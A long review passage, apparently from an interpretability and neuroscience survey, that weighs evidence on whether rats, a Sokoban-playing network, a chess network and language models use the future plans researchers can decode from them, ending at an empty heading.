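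Joshi, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Disruption of theta-timescale spiking impairs learning but spares hippocampal replay*, disrupted theta sequences but left replay intact. They used light to activate neurons in the medial septum, which helps set the theta rhythm. They did this at one phase of each theta cycle, and only while the rat was away from the food wells. Four rats received this stimulation during the first and last thirds of each session as they learned the W-shaped track. Eight control rats learned the same track.

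The treated rats learned the outbound rule much less well than the controls. After more than 300 trials, their choices between the outer arms showed no sign that they remembered which arm they had just visited. They also spent a median of 1.5 seconds at the choice point on outbound trips, compared with 0.7 seconds for controls. Their inbound learning did not differ significantly from the controls'. Individual place fields stayed the same, and the experimenters found no change in how often ripples occurred, how long they lasted or what the rats replayed during pauses on the track.

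If replay was really intact, it was not enough for the rats to learn the task. The result also gives reason to doubt that lost replay caused the deficit in the earlier W-track experiments. Jadhav and colleagues found that disrupting ripples harmed outbound choices and spared inbound ones, but Joshi and colleagues produced the same pattern with replay apparently unharmed. Disrupting any part of the hippocampus's work on this track may produce this pattern.

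The treated rats' hippocampus still represented places ahead of them. Near the choice point, the sweeps reached as far ahead as in controls, but no longer came at regular intervals. Joshi and colleagues suggest that regular timing lets the rat combine information about past and possible future places. If they are right, a decoder could read upcoming places from activity that the rest of the brain can no longer use properly.

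Other brain areas could have contributed to the impairment, because the medial septum sends signals to many areas besides the hippocampus. One reviewer of the paper also pointed out that rats that knew the rule but could not remember their last visit would make the same errors. The published analysis of replay covered only pauses on the track. In their reply to the reviewers, Joshi and colleagues report that ripples in the rest box were also as frequent and as long as in controls, but they had not yet finished analysing what those ripples represented.

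Other experiments have given conflicting results on whether theta sequences and replay can be disrupted separately. Joshi and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which stimulating inhibitory neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a main source of input to the hippocampus, disrupted theta sequences, later replay and learning. They suspect that this result differed from theirs because the stimulation site was different, although the two groups also measured replay differently. *Hippocampal cholecystokinin-expressing interneurons regulate temporal coding and contextual learning* (Rangel Guerrero, Balueva and colleagues, 2024) reports that silencing one type of inhibitory cell within the hippocampus disturbed the timing of place cells during exploration but enhanced replay in sleep, so disturbed timing does not always weaken replay.

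### Deleting one path before a choice

None of these experiments deleted or replaced a single decoded future path just before a choice. Gridchyn and colleagues came closest to deleting one because they selected replays by content, but they did so hours before the rats had to choose. Robinson and colleagues came closest to replacing one, but they inserted a place rather than a route. An experimenter could use Gridchyn and colleagues' method while making rats wait at a fork, interrupting replays that lead left on some trials and an equal number that lead elsewhere on others.

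The equipment cannot recognise a path until the hippocampus has replayed part of it. Most replays in Joshi and colleagues' rats moved at about 10 metres a second. Ciliberti and colleagues' system needs 30 milliseconds of activity from a single arm, during which such a replay covers about 30 centimetres. If the replay starts at the rat and runs outward, the brain has by then already received 30 centimetres of activity indicating left or right. Long arms would leave more of the replayed path to delete, but the brain would still have received the first part. A negative result would therefore be hard to interpret.

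The other difficulty is that Widloski and Foster found replays without bursts, which Ciliberti and colleagues' system would miss because it waits for a burst. Widloski and Foster's method finds these replays, but it decodes activity in 80-millisecond windows and tests whole events after they have finished, so it is too slow to interrupt them.

Nobody appears to have published such an experiment as of late 2026. It is easier to do in artificial networks, because researchers can change the content of a decoded plan before the network acts.

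## Does editing the decoded plan of a game-playing network change what it does?

Editing the decoded plan of a network that plays Sokoban often changes what the network does, as expected from the edit. The effect is strong for the boxes' planned routes and less consistent for the player's planned path.

### The Sokoban agent

Two research groups studied versions of the same network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. At each step of the game, the network receives the whole board, which has 8×8 playable squares, and moves the player up, down, left or right. It has three layers, each with 32 activations per square. Before each move, it runs through all three layers three times, in passes called ticks, and it carries its internal state over to the next step.

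Most of the network's calculations combine information about a square only with information about its immediate neighbours, and the activations for each square stay in a fixed place in the network. An experimenter can therefore edit the plan for one square without editing the plan for the others.

The DRC plays better with more time. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps at the start of a level, their probes predicted its later moves more and more accurately over the 15 extra ticks, although nothing on the board had changed. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent often walks in a circle without touching a box, usually near the start of a level, even though every step incurs a small penalty. Holding it still for six steps removed about 75% of the early circling. When they replaced circles with the same number of steps standing still, the agent followed its original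 course for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The circling therefore seems mainly to give the network time to compute.

### Steering the agent onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues' probes predict the player's next step onto each square and the next push of a box off it, with either a direction or "never" as the answer. To edit the plan at one square, the experimenters took the probe's weights w_k for a chosen answer k and added them to the square's activations g:

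g′ = g + w_k.

The edit raises the probe's score for answer k. If later parts of the network use the same pattern as the probe, the agent should behave as if k were part of its plan.

The experimenters built levels with a short route and a long one, and the unedited agent takes the short one. In one type of level, the player has to walk to the area with the boxes and targets. In the other, three boxes stand next to targets and the player can push the fourth to its target by either route. The experimenters designed 25 levels of each type, then rotated and reflected them to make eight versions of each, or 200 levels per type.

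The experimenters added the weights for "never" at every square of the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They added the "never" weights at every step, but stopped adding the direction weights once the player had stepped onto the chosen square or pushed the box off it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

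| Layer edited | Player's route: probe weights | Player's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors diverted the agent surprisingly often. Their success rates for the player's route had standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points, so some random vectors must have worked far better than others. A large disturbance along the short route may be enough to make the agent avoid it when another route is open. The result for boxes in layer 1 is therefore fairly weak evidence that the content of the edit mattered. The result for boxes in layer 3 is much stronger evidence, because random vectors almost never worked there.

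Much of the edit's effect came from its "never" part. When the experimenters left it out, success fell, and it fell much further for the player's route than for the box's. So for the player, they were largely closing one route and letting the network find the other. The effect was still content-specific, since the weights for "never" had more effect than random vectors, but closing a route is not the same as inserting a complete path.

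The directional edit covered only the first square of the long route, but in examples that Bush and colleagues decoded after four steps, the probes showed that the agent also planned to take the rest of that route. The network had apparently built a new plan around the edit.

Bush and colleagues used another set of 200 levels to test whether an edit could improve play. In these levels, a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. If the player pushes the near box straight onto its target, it blocks the corridor and the player can no longer finish the level. The unedited agent failed all of these levels, but it solved most of them if the experimenters first held it still for a few steps. Bush and colleagues then tried an edit in place of the extra time. They added either the direction the player would take to walk into the corridor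 or the direction that would move the near box out of the way. With either edit, the agent could solve levels it otherwise failed.

This result is harder to explain as a side effect, because an arbitrary disturbance would rarely make the agent play better. But the effect of each edit depended on the layer. In layer 2, editing the player's path was highly effective, while editing the box's route did no better than random vectors. In layer 3, editing the box's route was much more effective than editing the player's path. An experimenter who had tried only one layer could easily have concluded that one of the two representations was unused.

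### Editing one square on hard levels

Handmade levels with two workable routes make steering easy. Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on a standard set of hard Sokoban levels, using a DRC they had trained for about eight times as long. They edited the plan at a single square and checked whether the agent's behaviour changed to match.

They also used a more precise edit. If h is the list of activations, p is the probe's weights and α is the score that the experimenters want the probe to give, the edited activations are

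h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖².

Here h·p is the probe's current score, and ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared weights. If the score is already at least α, the edit does nothing. Otherwise it adds just enough of p to raise the score to α, which is the smallest change that works.

If h = (1, 1), p = (3, 4) and α = 32, the current score is 1×3 + 1×4 = 7, which is 25 short of the target α. The sum of the squared weights is 9 + 16 = 25, so the edit adds p once and gives h′ = (4, 5). The new score is 4×3 + 5×4 = 32, which equals the target.

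In this example, adding p, as Bush and colleagues did, gives the same result, but the two methods differ for other values of h. If h = (5, 5), the score is 35 and the precise edit doesn't change it, whereas adding p would raise it to 60. If h = (−3, −4), adding p would bring the score to 0, while the precise edit would bring it to 32. For probes that choose among several directions, Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores of the competing directions to zero.

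They tested four probes. The box-direction and player-direction probes predict future movements at each square, as before. The other two predict which box the player will move next and which target it will fill next. The F1 score in the table measures how well each probe predicts, accounting for both missed and false predictions. A perfect score is 100.

| Probe | F1 score | Edits that worked, on average | Positions where at least one alternative worked |
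|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Player direction | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

How well a probe predicted was not closely related to how much its edits influenced the network. The next-box probe predicted slightly better than the player-direction probe, but its edits worked slightly less often. Both probes predicted moderately well, but their edits had far less influence than the box-direction probe's. One possible explanation for the next-box result is that the next box follows from the planned routes, so a probe can decode it from activations even if the network never uses it separately. It would then be a by-product, like the plan of the hypothetical chooser B. But a failed edit is weak evidence of this, because the network might hold a second copy of the information that the edit did not change.

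The last column counts an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked in that position. Taufeeque and colleagues used this measure because they noticed that the agent tended not to follow edits that would obviously have trapped a box, for example against a wall. It raises the box-direction figure from 49.3% to 82.5%, but three independent attempts with a 49.3% chance each would succeed at least once 87% of the time. The same calculation gives roughly the reported figures for the other probes. The higher score is therefore compatible with the agent failing to follow only edits that call for bad pushes, but it does not show that this is why edits fail.

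### Why the player's path gave different results

The two studies seem to conflict about edits to the player's own planned path. These edits succeeded on at least 90% of Bush and colleagues' levels but only 7% of Taufeeque and colleagues' trials. Much of the gap probably comes from differences between the tests. Bush and colleagues edited many squares, repeated the edits at every step, and needed the agent only to choose one workable route over another. Taufeeque and colleagues edited a single square, on levels where a wrong step can ruin the puzzle, and tried to turn the agent in a direction that might not have been useful. They saw effects on the hard levels only with their more precise edit.

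The effect of an edit also depends on what the player is doing. In the levels where Bush and colleagues edited its path, the player was walking towards the boxes. On ordinary levels it is often pushing one, and the box's route then determines where the player must stand. Taufeeque and colleagues saw this in small test levels. When two paths were equally good, editing the player's direction determined which one the agent took. In a level with many possible paths, such edits had less influence, and edits to the box's direction guided the agent better. They conclude that the network gives priority to box routes and uses the player's directions as secondary guidance.

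If so, both results can be right. The player's represented path would guide the agent when it is free to walk, and have little effect when a planned push already fixes the next step. But the studies also used separately trained networks. A direct test would apply both kinds of edit to the same network on the same levels.

### What happens when the editing stops

Taufeeque and colleagues report that the agent usually replaces a poor inserted plan with a better one once the editing stops. In a nearly empty level, they used the box-direction probe to steer the agent along a roundabout route, which it followed for four steps. When they stopped editing at the fifth step, the network computed a shorter route and the agent took it.

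The network receives the board again at every step and keeps revising its plan, so a poor route must compete with any better routes the board allows. Taufeeque and colleagues also edited only the activations for the square where the box or player currently was, while those for the surrounding squares still described other routes. They suspect that this contradiction also explains some of the failed edits.

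The agent followed the roundabout route while the edits continued, so this kind of recovery does not show that the plan was unused. But an experimenter who made one edit and checked only where the box ended up would probably have missed the effect. A single edit could have a lasting effect when two routes were equally good. In one such level, the unedited agent took three steps to the right, came back and then went left. After an edit at the first step, it took the chosen path without turning back.

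### Finding the plan without a probe

A probe combines many activations, some of which may only correlate with the plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan in the network's individual channels instead. A channel is one of the 32 activations that a layer holds for every square, so the three layers have 96 channels in total. The researchers inspected all of them and found 59 that stored planned movements, which they named path channels. One of these is strongly active at the squares from which the player will later push a box to the right.

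Some path channels mainly represent movements within the next ten steps, and others represent movements from ten to about fifty steps ahead. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the long-range channel holds the later push until the earlier one is over, and then passes it to the short-range channel.

To test whether the agent needs the path channels, the researchers erased the values these channels had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from a single view of the board. The share of medium-difficulty levels that the agent solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels, so the number of channels does not explain the difference. The comparison is still uneven, because the other channels mostly hold short-lived information,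 so erasing their memory removes less. But the experiment shows that the agent depends heavily on what the path channels store. Its box plan looks more like that of hypothetical chooser A than that of chooser C, who has a good backup.

The researchers then edited the path channels directly at 10,000 moments of play, and counted a success if they could make the agent take any alternative action. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the box-direction probe. Editing the player channels worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the player-direction probe. The player channels matter only when the player is not pushing a box, so their score might have been higher if the researchers had left out moments when it was.

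They conclude that the earlier probes found "a predictive, not causal representation", because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. That description fits the player-direction probe, whose edits seriously underestimated the influence of the player's planned path, but it is too strong for the box-direction probe, whose edits worked almost as often as the direct edits.

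### How the network builds a route

Because the researchers knew where the plan is stored, they could also examine how the network builds it. When the board appears, the network activates path channels beside the boxes, the targets and the player. Its connections then extend each piece of route by about one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The connections that continue a route straight ahead are stronger than those that make it turn, so routes tend to run straight until something stops them.

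Walls produce negative activity in the path channels. The connections that extend a route also carry this negative activity back along it, which erases the last part of a blocked route and lets another branch grow. The researchers tested this in a large level where the plan grew backwards from a target, reached a wall and then retreated. When they forced the activity at the wall to be positive, the planned route continued through the wall instead of retreating.

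They repeated the test on 512 levels, at moments when the activity for one planned square had suddenly dropped after a neighbouring square's activity turned negative. Making the neighbour's activity positive prevented the drop in 85.1% of cases in the long-range channels and 48.9% in the short-range ones. The effect is probably weaker in the short-range channels because negative activity there also has other functions, including choosing between competing directions.

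That choice depends on connections that let channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square. If the "down" channel is slightly stronger than the "right" channel, "down" soon silences "right". When the researchers removed the connections between these two directions in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

Another intervention improved the agent's performance by strengthening the plan. The DRC was trained on small boards, and on much larger ones its planned routes faded before they reached the box. In a series of levels with long zigzag corridors, it could solve boards up to 15 by 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the internal state by 1.2 raised the limit to 25 by 25. Increasing the weights much further made the activity chaotic and left the network unable to abandon bad routes.

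The researchers found similar path channels and connections in four other networks they had trained independently, but ran their detailed causal tests on only one network. They also do not explain when the agent leaves one box and turns to another, or why shifting the player by a single square sometimes changes which plan the network selects.

### Does the agent search among plans?

The edits show that the agent uses a plan, but not how it chose it. Bush and colleagues argue that it finds the plan by searching. They count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. Their evidence for evaluation comes mostly from watching decoded plans develop. In some levels, the network first plans to push a box through a short corridor, which turns out to be impossible, and then switches to a longer route that works. In others,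 it plans to send two boxes to the same target and then reassigns one. When the experimenters added a wall in the middle of a game, the decoded route moved around it.

They also varied how far ahead the agent had to plan, using additional levels in which an obvious first push blocks a corridor. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor was two squares long and three when it was 14 squares long. One would expect this if a route has to extend back from the far end before it can affect the first move.

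In the 2025 revision of their earlier paper, however, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search in the sense of comparing plans by their predicted value. They looked for separate values attached to competing plans and found none. The extra time the agent needed on a level was also unrelated to how many positions a standard search algorithm had to examine there. They acknowledged that the network might be searching by some other rule.

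The work on path channels narrows the disagreement. The network develops competing routes and removes those that run into walls, so it evaluates whether a route is possible. Its choice between possible routes is less like ordinary search. In one test, the researchers loaded the network's internal state with two partly drawn routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing its last two squares. The network completed both and kept the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network kept the shorter one.

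The agent's usual preference for short routes therefore seems to arise because short routes connect sooner and the first route to connect suppresses the others. The network does not have to calculate which route is shorter. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues compare the strength of path-channel activity to an estimate of value, calling it "sort of a value function" in the slides for *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. They also present the agent as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself pursues a goal by optimising.

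Whether this counts as search depends on how much evaluation the definition requires. The network rejects impossible routes and selects among competing ones, which is enough for a loose definition. Taufeeque and colleagues adopted a stricter definition, which requires the network to choose the plan with the best predicted outcome. The test with the two partly drawn routes is good evidence that it does not always do so.

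### Look-ahead in a chess network

Sokoban boards are small, and the DRC's layout makes its plans unusually easy to find. An earlier paper, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), tested a much stronger player, the network inside the leading chess program Leela Chess Zero. The full program searches through many possible continuations, but the researchers used the network alone, which proposes a move after a single pass through its layers.

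The researchers chose puzzles in which the right first move depends on what can follow it, and which a weaker network got wrong. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position with a different best move. They then used activation patching, copying the activations for one square from the altered position into the network's run on the original. Patching the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, had some of the largest effects, making the network less likely to choose the correct first move. The researchers also found components that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. In positions where the network had found a single best line of play, a simple probe could predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

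This is good evidence that information stored at the squares of future moves affects the present move. Patching is less specific than the Sokoban edits, because it replaces everything the network stores about a square, including the pieces and threats already there. The researchers also did not insert a chosen future line and see the network play towards it. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found effects from moves up to seven turns ahead, as well as signs that the network considers more than one line. How far it looked ahead depended strongly on the position.

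### Simulated routes and hippocampal replay

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) linked work on neural networks to replay in rats in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*. They trained an agent to find a goal in small mazes whose walls changed from one episode to the next. After finding the goal, the agent restarted from a random place and had to find its way back. At each step, it could either move or perform a "rollout", in which it simulated a series of moves drawn from its current tendencies. A rollout took less time than a real move but still reduced the time left for collecting rewards. The network then received the rollout's result as input, including whether the simulated route had reached the goal.

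The researchers could therefore control the simulated routes and measure their effects. The agent took shorter routes to the goal when it performed more rollouts before setting off than when it performed few or none. It also became more likely to take the first step of an imagined route after a rollout that reached the goal, and less likely after one that failed.

A failed rollout thus helped the agent avoid the path it represented. Replay in rats might work the same way, which would explain why rats sometimes take the path they replay and sometimes avoid it. If so, the match between replay and behaviour should depend on whether the replayed path reaches the goal, and testing for this is better than only counting matches. Jensen and colleagues did so using Widloski and Foster's recordings of rats in an arena with movable barriers. The rats' next movements agreed more often with replays that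 reached the goal than with those that did not. Like the agent's rollouts, the replays also tended to go around the barriers and reached the goal more often than expected by chance.

Jensen and colleagues built their agent's network to receive its rollouts, so training determined only when the agent used rollouts and how it responded to them. The model therefore shows that replay-like sequences can improve choices if another part of the system takes them as input, but the evidence in rats is still only a correlation between replay and movement.

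## Do language models use the future words that can be decoded from them?

Language models use some of the future words that researchers can decode from them, but the clear cases cover short distances, such as choosing "an" before "accountant" or choosing a rhyme one line ahead. Researchers can also decode the topic of the next paragraph and the kind of event coming up in a story, but there is much less evidence that models use this information as a plan.

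A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position in the text, it computes activations layer by layer, and the activations at the last position determine the next token. Each position can also use activations stored at earlier positions, through a mechanism called attention. A model could therefore choose a word early, store it and retrieve it a line later, or it could choose a suitable word only when it has to write it.

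### Counting decodable content as planning

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, treat successful probing as planning. Their probes used a model's activations for the prompt, before it had written any of its answer, to predict six properties of that answer: its length, its number of reasoning steps, the animal a story would feature, the option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning, whether its answer to a hard question would be correct, and whether its verdict on a factual claim would match the truth. The probes did better than chance on all six in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). In further tests on models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probes did better on the larger models within each family.

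Much of this could follow from the prompt alone. A request for an essay leads to a longer answer than a request for a date, and a probe can detect that difference even if the model has not chosen a length in advance. This is even clearer for correctness, because a probe may predict a wrong answer from the difficulty of the question, without the model having planned to be wrong.

Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. Estimates from models without instruction training barely correlated with the real lengths, and most instruction-trained models did only slightly better. The probes predicted length far more accurately. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that models have little awareness of their plans, but it could equally mean that the activations contain information about length that the models don't use, even when it would help.

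Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, adopt a similar definition, under which a model plans paragraphs if researchers can decode a paragraph's content before the model writes it. In one of their methods, they took the activations at a paragraph break in Llama-3.2-3B and put them into a copy of the model whose input was otherwise blank. The paragraphs this copy wrote scored 0.43 for similarity to the originals, compared with 0.20 for text written from a blank input and 0.82 for text written from the full context. This was slightly less than the 0.50 the model scored when given the first five tokens of the original paragraph.

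This transplant comes closer to a causal test than a probe does, because the copy clearly uses what it receives. But the copy has no other information to use. In the original run, the model can attend to the prompt at every step and get the topic from there, so it may not need the information stored at the paragraph break.

Pochinkov and colleagues used the same method on Gemma-2-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, to find out when information about the next paragraph appears. Averaged over 20 pairs of topics, the similarity between the decoded text and the coming topic was 0.12 just before the paragraph break, 0.48 at the break, and 0.65 just after it. The topic becomes decodable at about the point where it is needed to choose the next token, and they conclude that the model is relatively short-sighted.

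### Useful now or stored for later?

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes pre-caching and breadcrumbs, two competing explanations for why researchers could decode later tokens. In pre-caching, a model computes something at one position only because it will help at a later one. Breadcrumbs are features that help to predict the next token and also happen to be useful later.

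Ordinary training encourages both. Let θ_i be the model's weights as used at position i, and ℓ_j its error in predicting the token that follows position j. Training adjusts the weights according to the sum

∑_i ∑_{j ≥ i} ∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i.

The terms with j = i improve the prediction at position i, while those with j > i change the computation at position i in ways that improve later predictions. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without the j > i terms, so training did not reward pre-caching. If a myopic model predicts text much worse than an ordinary one, pre-caching must matter.

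They first checked the method on an artificial task where pre-caching helps. At each step the network had to output the current number x or, at random steps, the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing each sine when its number arrives is much easier than computing all ten at once. When the sum was required 30% of the time, the ordinary network's error was 0.003 and the myopic network's was 1.03. Always answering zero would have given an error of 1.26, so the myopic network did hardly better than that.

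On natural text the difference was small. An ordinary GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters had an error of 3.28, compared with 3.40 for a myopic one. A model that could see only the current token had an error of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text. Wu and colleagues concluded that small models leave mostly breadcrumbs. But the gap grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters, the largest size they tested. Today's leading models are far larger, so the result is weak evidence about them.

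Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that pre-caching can be important without being what probes detect. In very small models trained on children's stories, myopic training raised the error from 2.53 to 3.29, a far larger loss than in GPT-2. They then turned to Gemma 2 2B, which has 2 billion parameters, and removed one feature at a time at a given position. For each feature they calculated

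Q = (total change in predictions of later tokens) / (change in prediction of the next token).

A high Q suggests a pre-cached feature. They also trained a simple decoder to predict tokens up to five places ahead, and found that it relied less on features with a high Q. So in this model, decoders seem to predict later tokens mainly from features that serve the next token. But this finding is based on averages over ordinary text, so it could easily miss a plan that forms only in special cases, such as at the end of a line of verse.

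Rofin and colleagues add a third source of decodable information. A model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position also tends to appear at positions where it isn't. In a network trained on the board game Othello, they could decode the state of squares that did not affect the next legal move, though less accurately than that of squares that did.

Later positions can read both breadcrumbs and pre-cached features, so researchers still have to intervene on the model to find out whether it uses a particular future word.

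### A rhyme chosen before the line

The first strong causal evidence came in 2025 from a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had trained an auxiliary network to split the model's activations into features, each responding mainly to one recognisable concept. At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

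When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line that ended in "light", the "green" injection produced a line about a green meadow. "Green" does not rhyme with "light", so the model could not have chosen it just by looking for a rhyme when it reached the end of the line.

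In the rabbit couplet, the same edit had an effect only at the line break. This makes it more likely that the model stores a plan there, because a general push towards words about rabbits or colours should have worked at other positions too. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their auxiliary network may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. The 70% success rate measures how well an artificial plan works, not how often the model makes its own.

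Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the rabbit test on Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model whose size is also unpublished, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one network to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending. They edited this description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then converted the original and edited descriptions into activations, subtracted the original from the edited one, and added the difference to the model's own activations at the line break only.

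A strong enough edit stopped the model from ending the line with "rabbit" and made "mouse" and "house" its most common endings. The edit succeeded about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, including one about a mouse in a cat's house. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that they may have edited the wrong layer, that the plan may be spread over several tokens, or that their reconstruction may be imperfect.

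This is good evidence that what the model represents at the break affects the rhyme. It is weaker evidence of a planned word than the Haiku experiment, because it covers only one couplet and the edit also replaced carrots with cheese. A line about cheese may well end with a mouse even if the model has planned nothing. But descriptions of this kind sometimes contain false details, and the edit tests the description in a way that reading it could not.

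### Planning forwards and backwards

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning in a language model. In forward planning, a representation of a future word or concept causes the model to produce it later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write the words that prepare for it. For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin". If removing that representation stops the model from later writing "Austin", the model has planned forward. It hasn't planned backward, because the next word, "is", would be the same for any capital.

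Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test uses English articles. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an accountant". It must choose the article before it writes the noun, so a correct choice suggests that it already represents the noun. They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. All five were right on more than 80% of the examples that required "a". Only the largest passed 80% on the examples that required "an", and the two smallest always chose "a" there.

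Hanna and Ameisen then searched for planning features, which they defined as features active on the last word of the prompt that either promoted the planned noun or responded mostly to text containing it. They set these features to zero in examples the model had got right and multiplied them by five in examples it had got wrong. Removing the features made the model less likely to choose "an" where "an" was correct, and boosting them made it much more likely to do so. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct. Boosting random features never helped, and removing them only occasionally did harm.

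The difference between "a" and "an" probably arises because "a" is far more common in English, so a model that has lost its plan will still usually write "a" by default. The fact that "a" was unaffected therefore doesn't show that the model had no plan in those cases. Like the hypothetical chooser C, the model can reach the same answer by a second method when the plan is gone.

Another possible explanation is that the "accountant" feature directly raises the probability of "an" because the two words often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while freezing the model's other features, which left only the direct effect. Removing the planning features then did less harm, and boosting them hurt about as often as it helped. Much of the original effect must therefore have passed through other features, including ones that promote "an" in general.

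Because "an accountant" could work as a single unit, much like one long word, Hanna and Ameisen also point to a task in which the number of dogs drops from five to one and the model must write "is" rather than "are" before the number. "Is 1 dog" is much less plausible as a fixed unit. Some smaller models could work out the number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", so they had the answer but didn't use it to choose the verb.

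The planned word in these tasks comes only one or two tokens after the choice that depends on it. In another experiment, Hanna and Ameisen steered the models with the same planning features. The models often wrote the planned noun but seldom adjusted the article to fit, so it is apparently easier to make a model write a particular word than to make it adjust the words before it.

### Do the words before the rhyme prepare for it?

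Couplets require a longer plan. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines. The 14-billion-parameter model found a full rhyme for about 60% of them, or about 80% counting rhymes that match only in their vowels. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyming sound and boosted those for a different sound. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the second line then rhymed with the new sound about 40% of the time. The decoded rhyme therefore causes the later word, which satisfies the condition for forward planning.

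To test for backward planning, the researchers took lines the model had written with and without steering, removed the last word from each, and had the model supply a new one while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the steered lines to prepare for that rhyme, it should have found the rhyme more often from those lines. It found it about equally often from both. When the researchers switched the steering off, the model completed the steered lines with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. Steering had changed the words in the middle of the line, but apparently not in a way that made the new rhyme fit better.

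The features active during writing suggest why. When the model begins the second line, they show little sign of a planned ending. Near the end of the line, features that mark this position become active, and the model retrieves the rhyming sound from the first line. It seems to keep the rhyming sound available and choose the word late.

Hanna and Ameisen did find some planning over a few words. Occasionally a feature for "night" was active shortly before the model wrote "in the night". When they steered the models with such features on children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote whole phrases leading up to the feature's word. These features appeared in only a small minority of the couplets.

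Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion about backward planning. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. To steer a line from rhyming with "sick" to rhyming with "pain", they averaged the activations for many first lines of each kind and added

1.5 × (average for "pain" lines − average for "sick" lines)

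to the activations at a single token. In most models the second line took the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed at all.

They then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model complete what was left. If a line was written to lead up to a rhyme, the model should still tend to end it with that rhyme, even without seeing the first line. All the models reproduced the original rhyme more often than chance. They completed lines written under steering with the new rhyme about as often as they completed ordinary lines with the original one. In one example, Gemma2 9B, steered away from its original ending, "sing", wrote of being "bathed in a golden light", where "golden" makes "light" a natural ending.

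The two tests may conflict because only Maar and colleagues removed the first line. In Hanna and Ameisen's test it remained in view, so the model could take the rhyme from there whatever the second line contained. Removing it left the second line as the only clue to the rhyme, which made the test more sensitive to weak preparation. But Maar and colleagues' steering may also change more than the rhyme. First lines that end in "night" or "light" are probably often about darkness and the sky, so steering with the averages could make the second line about those subjects too. Words about the sky would then make "light" more likely, even if the model had not worked backwards from a rhyme.

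In every model, steering worked on the last word of the first line, usually in the lower layers. But an edit there may effectively change the word the model has just read, which would also affect a model that chose its rhyme at the last moment. Steering at the line break, as was done in Claude 3.5 Haiku, is better evidence of a stored plan, but among these models it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

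Maar and colleagues also steered the answers to questions. In all 23 models, pushing the model from a noun that takes "an" towards one that takes "a" usually changed the article to match. Hanna and Ameisen found that injected nouns seldom changed the article, but they used only features tied to the noun. The averages that Maar and colleagues used include everything that distinguishes the two sets of questions, possibly including a signal for the article itself, so their stronger effect may not come from the noun alone.

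### Planning and improvising in the same model

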